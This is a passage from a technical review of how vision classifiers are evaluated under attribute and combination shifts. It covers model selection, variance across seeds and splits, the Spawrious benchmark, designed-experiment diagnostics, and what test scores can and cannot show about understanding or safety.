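On Colored MNIST, where the link between images and labels changes between domains, IRM leads by almost 12 points under oracle selection but has no lead under in-distribution selection. IRM has settings that work well, but selecting for accuracy on the training domains doesn't find them.

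Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that oracle selection in their study is not a strict upper bound. They allowed only 20 settings and always used the final model of a run, so a longer search might have found a better model. On the Office-Home dataset, ordinary training scored slightly lower with the oracle (67.1%) than with in-distribution selection (67.5%), though the difference is within the error bars. They don't regard oracle selection as a valid way to compare methods, and they ask researchers who use it to label the results as oracle results and limit their own access to the test domain.

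Oracle selection can also distort comparisons. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that it favours methods with more settings to adjust, because each setting is another chance to fit the test data. An elaborate network with ten settings therefore gets more help than an ordinary one with two.

In-distribution selection can also be biased towards a model that relies on a shortcut, because the validation images contain the same correlations as the training images, as *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues. In the earlier example with two shapes and two colours, the colour rule is right on 90% of the training distribution and 50% of the uniform test. Suppose another model uses the outline and is right on 88% of both. In-distribution selection picks the colour rule, which is 38 percentage points less accurate on the uniform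 test.

The score under in-distribution selection is what users would get if they had only ordinary held-out images. Users who also know the colour of each image could weight the validation set as they weight the training set, if it includes images of every combination, but the method would then depend on colour labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats selection with such labels as a form of oracle selection, at least for methods presented as not needing them. It uses in-distribution selection in its own comparison to prevent leaks from the test set, but does not call this the only right way.

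Leaving out a training domain for validation gave lower scores on average, even though it looks closer to the real test. For ordinary training, Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 points of the 3.2-point difference. Camposampiero and colleagues had a similar result when they kept one combination out of training for validation. A validation set with one kind of novelty does not necessarily favour the model that handles another kind.

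### Three new combinations are a small sample

With n = 3 and k = 2, the training set leaves out three of the nine combinations. A test with 10,000 images of those three has a standard error of half a point, but it covers only three new combinations. A classifier might get one of them nearly always right and another nearly always wrong.

For a claim about new combinations in general, a rough formula for the standard error is

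SE² ≈ p(1 − p)/N + σ_seed²/S + σ_comb²/C

Here p is the accuracy, N the number of test images, S the number of training runs with different random seeds, and C the number of held-out combinations. The two σ terms measure how much accuracy varies between seeds and between combinations. The formula treats the three sources of variation as independent and the held-out combinations as a random sample.

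Suppose accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds and 20 points between combinations. With 10,000 images, three seeds and three combinations, the images contribute 0.5 points of standard error, the seeds 1.7 and the combinations 11.5, and the combined standard error is 11.7 points. With 100,000 images it would still be 11.7, and only testing more combinations would reduce it much.

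Uselis and colleagues use one fixed rule to choose which combinations to hold out. This makes their splits easy to reproduce, but they don't measure how much results vary between splits. On a 3 by 3 grid, there are six ways to hold out three cells so that each row and column loses exactly one. Three of these can be chosen to cover each of the nine cells once, so three training runs would give a score for every combination when it is held out.

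The choice of cells can make a large difference to the score. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built a set of generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, with breed as the label. In their "many-to-many" tests, two breeds appear only against one pair of backgrounds during training, and the other two breeds only against another pair. The two pairs of breeds then swap backgrounds in the test. The three versions of this test differ only in which breeds and backgrounds go together. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet scored 72.5%, 51.4% and 47.0% on them.

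A study that used only one version could have reported anything from 47% to 73% for the same network and design. Lynch and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation for the difference. They chose the versions partly by how difficult they were for ordinary training, so results on randomly picked splits would probably vary less.

### Differences between training seeds

Random seeds determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, with different seeds and ways of setting the initial parameters. These are the average accuracies from 2020, with the standard deviation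 between copies in brackets:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ObjectNet contains new photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on test data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. The accuracy of ResNet-50 copies trained with different random seeds varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their ImageNet accuracy did not reliably indicate which copies would do well on altered images.

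Variation on this scale can easily produce a false ranking. If two equally good methods each have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and researchers train one network with each, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. One of them would lead by five points or more about one time in seven. With ten seeds per method, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores falls to about 1.1 points.

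Pixelation changes p(x | y), so we can't use these figures to estimate how much results vary between seeds in an attribute shift test. That variation could be larger or smaller, depending on the split. If the training labels don't determine which attribute to follow, two seeds could in principle produce opposite rules.

Models with similar average accuracy can also differ in their answers to individual images. The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two of them gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Some disagreement is inevitable when three quarters of the answers are wrong, since two models can give different wrong answers to the same image. D'Amour and colleagues therefore checked whether random errors alone could explain the variation in accuracy. On ImageNet they could (p = 0.20), but on ObjectNet this was unlikely (p =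 0.002), so some copies were systematically better than others.

In medical imaging, one study estimated that 86% of classification papers had a more than 5% probability of falsely claiming that one model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed variation to that estimate. In simulations, this raised the amount of evidence needed to claim an improvement.

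Luck can also affect the search for good settings. To account for this, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times with new settings, starting parameters and data splits, and calculated the error bars from the repetitions. If they had repeated only the final training run, the error bars would not have reflected the chance that one method had a lucky search.

### Which part of the classifier fails

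A network can fail on a new combination because its representation lacks the attribute or because the final layer uses it incorrectly. In the middle phase that Uselis and colleagues described, the attributes were perfectly decodable, so the original final layer used available information incorrectly. The rest of the network may still be partly at fault, because a decodable representation may not let a final layer infer the missing cells, as the earlier example with one number per combination showed.

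The two interpretations lead to different fixes. If designers can obtain a few labelled images of every combination, they can refit the final layer and leave the rest unchanged. If they can't, they need a representation that places new combinations where the existing final layer can classify them correctly.

In question answering, a low score doesn't measure vision alone, because the reasoning step can also fail, as it did for the oracle of Kapl and colleagues. Plain classification tests vision more directly, since naming the shape of one object doesn't require such reasoning.

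In both tasks, it helps to know the ceiling, which is the accuracy of a network trained on labelled images of all combinations. If that network reaches only 85% on small or ambiguous objects, a network with 80% accuracy on unseen combinations has lost five points because the combinations are new, and its other fifteen points of error have other causes.

### A gap without known correlations

Researchers often attribute a generalisation gap to a spurious correlation, where imbalances in the training data lead a network to rely on the wrong attribute. Earlier work suggested balancing and augmentation as remedies. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance* (2022), Lynch, Kaddour and Silva tested whether spurious correlations explain the whole gap by building a dataset without any correlation they could think of between interpretable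 attributes. Their classifiers still did worse on the shifted images.

One possible reason is that images also differ in quantities that nobody listed as attributes, such as area in pixels. Suppose the small and large hearts in the training set cover 300 and 600 pixels, and the small and large squares cover 400 and 800. Size and shape are independent, yet area alone identifies the shape of every training image. A classifier that uses area would fail on medium shapes, because a medium heart of 450 pixels is closest in area to a small square, and a medium square of 600 pixels has the same area as a large heart.

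Chance correlations can also remain after balancing. In a random sample of 1,000 images, two unrelated attributes typically have a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative. Each of these correlations is weak, but a network can combine many of them. A complete grid removes them only if the training set uses every image in the chosen cells.

A network may also fail without any misleading clue, because an unseen value can require it to extend a rule beyond the range covered in training. This is difficult even with perfectly balanced data.

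The change in attribute frequencies or values still caused the remaining gap, but the gap alone doesn't show that the network relied on a correlated attribute. Showing that requires evidence about the errors. D'Amour and colleagues describe one suitable method, contrastive evaluation, in which researchers alter a single property of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

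A renderer makes it easy to change an object's colour and keep everything else the same. If a network classifies a red heart correctly but classifies the same heart as a square when it is blue, colour affected the answer. Repeating the comparison for many hearts shows how often that happens, but not why. The network may use colour to predict shape, or it may process an unfamiliar colour badly. The pattern of errors can help distinguish these explanations. If blue went with squares in training, a network that uses colour to predict shape should misclassify blue hearts as squares rather than as some third shape.

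### From simple scenes to photographs

Failures on simple scenes may carry over to photographs, but simple scenes aren't easier in every way. A network that can't separate the colour of a heart from its shape against a black background has failed at an apparently easier task than finding a dog in a cluttered picture, so it is reasonable to expect similar failures on photographs. However, simple scenes offer few clues besides the controlled attributes, while photographs offer more, both useful and misleading. The strong, uniform colours of simple scenes may also make a network unusually likely to use colour as a shortcut.

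Spawrious tests whether the problem persists in more realistic pictures. Lynch and colleagues produced 152,064 images with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. The prompts specified the breed, location, fur colour, pose and time of day. A captioning program then described each picture, and the researchers discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog".

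There are also one-to-one tests, in which each breed has its own common background in training and shares a rarer one, a beach, with the other breeds. For example, 97% of the bulldogs are in the jungle and 3% on a beach in one training domain, and 87% and 13% in the other. The test images then place each breed against a background that belonged to a different breed, so the correlation is reversed and the combinations of breed and background did not appear in training.

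All methods scored 98% to 99% in distribution. On the hardest many-to-many test, none exceeded 70% in 2023, even with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The models were selected using in-distribution data, so these scores aren't best-case figures.

The errors are consistent with a reliance on backgrounds. In the hardest one-to-one test, the network most often mistook dachshunds for labradors. The test dachshunds stood in snow, the usual background of labradors in training. But the networks didn't rely on background alone. In a many-to-many test, a rule that used the background to choose between the two groups of breeds, and then the dog to choose within the group, would be right on every training image and wrong on every test image. The networks scored 47% to 73%, well above the 0% this rule would score and also above the 25% expected from guessing.

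Spawrious therefore extends the evidence beyond coloured shapes, but its images are less tightly controlled and are still not photographs. The generator can leave out part of what the prompt describes or change something else along with the background. For example, images with snow may also have different poses or lighting. The caption filter removes images without a dog, but a caption containing "dog" doesn't confirm the breed.

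The ranking of methods is even less likely to carry over. MMD-AAE, which is designed to give images from different domains similar representations, had the best average on Spawrious, 71.9%, with a ResNet-18. When only the network was changed, to a ResNet-50, MMD-AAE scored 70.2%, no better than ordinary training, and CORAL, another method of this type, led with 77.5%.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and measured their accuracy on 172 pairs of training and shifted data. On some pairs, shifted accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy, as Miller and colleagues had found. On others, networks with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy differed widely in shifted accuracy, all networks failed on the shifted data, or the two accuracies were unrelated. The networks' ranking also changed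 from pair to pair.

Higher in-distribution accuracy did not systematically go with lower shifted accuracy on any pair of datasets tested, so improving in-distribution accuracy remained a sensible default. But conclusions from one kind of shift often failed for another, and the direction of the shift mattered. For example, accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, predicted shifted accuracy better when the shift was from artificial to real images than when it was from real to artificial ones.

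More recent direct evidence on attribute shifts in renderings and photographs is limited. For a master's thesis, Leinberger (2026) used the video game engine Unreal Engine 5 to build scenes with 3D objects matched to ImageNet's classes. The scenes can be used to test CLIP and DINOv2 under controlled changes of viewpoint, material and surroundings. Such tests go from photographs to renderings, so their results don't show whether a finding about networks trained on renderings would hold for photographs. The results are also harder to interpret because web-scale training sets contain a mix of domains, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined, and a network trained on such a set may already have seen rendered scenes.

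A more direct approach would be to train separate networks on the rendered and photographed versions of MPI3D, using the same split. If colour is easier than shape and higher coverage helps in both versions, these findings don't depend on the renderer. They could still depend on having one object on a robot arm in a closed rig.

### Testing several attributes in one experiment

Most studies choose an attribute shift first and then measure its effect. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, starts from a trained network and tries to find out which attributes cause its errors. The method comes from the statistical design of experiments, which deals with measuring the effects of many variables from few trials. It has four steps:

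1. *Generate test images by a plan.* With five attributes at two settings each, a complete set has 32 combinations. A fractional factorial design uses a balanced part of them, in which each setting of an attribute occurs equally often.
2. *Measure the effect of each attribute.* Run the network on the images, record its loss on each one, and group the losses by the value of one attribute. Then calculate F = MS_between / MS_within, where MS_between measures how far the group averages lie apart and MS_within measures the variation inside the groups. Without any effect, F is about 1. Repeat this for every attribute, and correct for the number of tests.
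3. *Classify the problem.* If the network does much worse on rare or missing values of an attribute, treat it as a coverage problem. Otherwise, if a nuisance attribute affects the loss, treat it as a shortcut.
4. *Generate new training images.* For a coverage problem, render varied images with the missing values. For a shortcut, render pairs of images that differ only in the nuisance attribute, and penalise the network if it represents them differently. Then repeat the measurement.

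Sarkar tried this on dSprites, with shape as the label. The 30,000 training images had two deliberate faults: horizontal position always corresponded to shape, and most orientations were missing. The measurement detected both, with an F of 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for position. The table shows the accuracy after further training on different sets of additional images, with the same number of images in each set.

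| Additional images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Targeted at the two faults, with the penalty | 75.1% |
| Targeted at the two faults, without the penalty | 79.0% |
| Random images from the balanced distribution | 82.4% |
| Random variation of all attributes (domain randomisation) | 85.1% |

The targeted images raised accuracy by 29 points, but random balanced images raised it more. Sarkar lists the random sets as reference points because they draw on the full balanced distribution, but anyone with a renderer that exposes all the attributes can sample from that distribution too. The experiment supports the method as a diagnostic tool but doesn't show that it reduces the number of training images needed.

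The F of 2.1 is surprisingly small for an attribute that predicted shape perfectly in training. A likely reason is that the method looks at one attribute at a time. Take a network that uses only colour and has learned from red hearts and blue squares. If the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the result is:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.5 for each colour and each shape, so F is zero for both attributes, even though the network is wrong on half of the grid. The errors depend on the combination of colour and shape, which statisticians call an interaction. Failures on unseen combinations often have this form. Sarkar acknowledges that the current version can miss interactions and suggests analysing several attributes together.

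A very small plan makes this worse. Sarkar gives eight images as enough for five attributes. In a standard plan of eight, some attribute's setting is determined by two others. For example, it might be high exactly when the other two are equal. Its own effect then can't be separated from their interaction. A plan of 16 images avoids this. The dSprites experiment used 5,000 balanced images for the measurement, so it doesn't test such small plans.

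A second experiment used segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. The training scenes varied only in the objects' material. The measurement pointed to background complexity (F = 89.8) and to missing examples of partly hidden objects. The overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.948 to 0.998 with targeted images and the penalty, to 0.9995 with targeted images alone, and to 1.000 with random images. The task was therefore too easy to distinguish the approaches.

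With the penalty, F for the background fell to 9.8, but F for the camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and F for light intensity from 10.3 to 97.6. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer, meaning that suppressing reliance on one nuisance attribute may increase reliance on others. The increases may also reflect low variation within groups. F compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and a nearly perfect network has little variation left, so a tiny but regular effect of the camera can produce a large F. Reports of F would therefore also need to give the size of the loss in each group.

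The method can also reveal a fault in the image generator. Sarkar compared a generator whose attributes were independent with one in which changing the drawing style also changed the object's size by up to 30%. F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. This check is useful for programs like Stable Diffusion, where nobody can guarantee that one attribute changes alone. But all three experiments so far have used simple generated images, and the method can measure only the attributes that a generator lets the experimenter set.

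### From scores to claims about understanding and safety

Saying that a network "understands" shape suggests that, besides being highly accurate, it would recognise shapes in any colour, size or setting, and perhaps use them in other tasks. Attribute shift tests can check some of these expectations one by one. A single clear failure can refute the general claim, but success on any number of tests supports it only for the attributes and ranges that the designers varied.

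Test scores alone don't show whether a classifier is safe to use. The uniform test gives every combination equal weight, but in use one combination may be a thousand times as common as another, and a rare error may do the most harm. Even if a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 images of a combination, its true error rate on that combination could still be about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

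Networks that perform alike on a test can also behave differently under conditions the test doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, each with a different random seed. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from four types of camera seen in training, but their reliability differed markedly on images from a fifth type that was not.

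| Typical result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy is low, but a balanced training set of the same size gives high accuracy on the same images | The training frequencies caused the drop | Which rule the network learned, and whether other networks would do the same |
| Shifted accuracy is high at an epoch chosen on the test set | Training passed through a good model | Whether a user without the test images would choose it |
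| One method leads by five points on one split | It did better on those combinations with those seeds | Whether the lead survives other seeds, combinations and networks |
| More images of the same combinations don't help, as del Río and colleagues found with 8 colours | Training set size was not the limiting factor there | Whether more images would help with more diversity, as they did with 216 colours |
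| A linear classifier fitted on all combinations recovers shape | The representation contains shape | Whether the original classifier uses it, and whether new combinations fit the same pattern |
| A gap remains after the designers remove all known correlations | Correlations between the named attributes are not the only cause | Whether unnamed clues or the new values themselves are responsible |
| Shape answers stay correct in new colours and sizes, so the network "understands" shape | Its answers are insensitive to colour and size within the tested range | Other attributes, new shapes, photographs and other tasks |
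| The network makes no errors on any rendered test, so it is "safe" | Its error rate is low under the rendered conditions | Conditions nobody rendered, the frequencies met in use, and the cost of the remaining errors |
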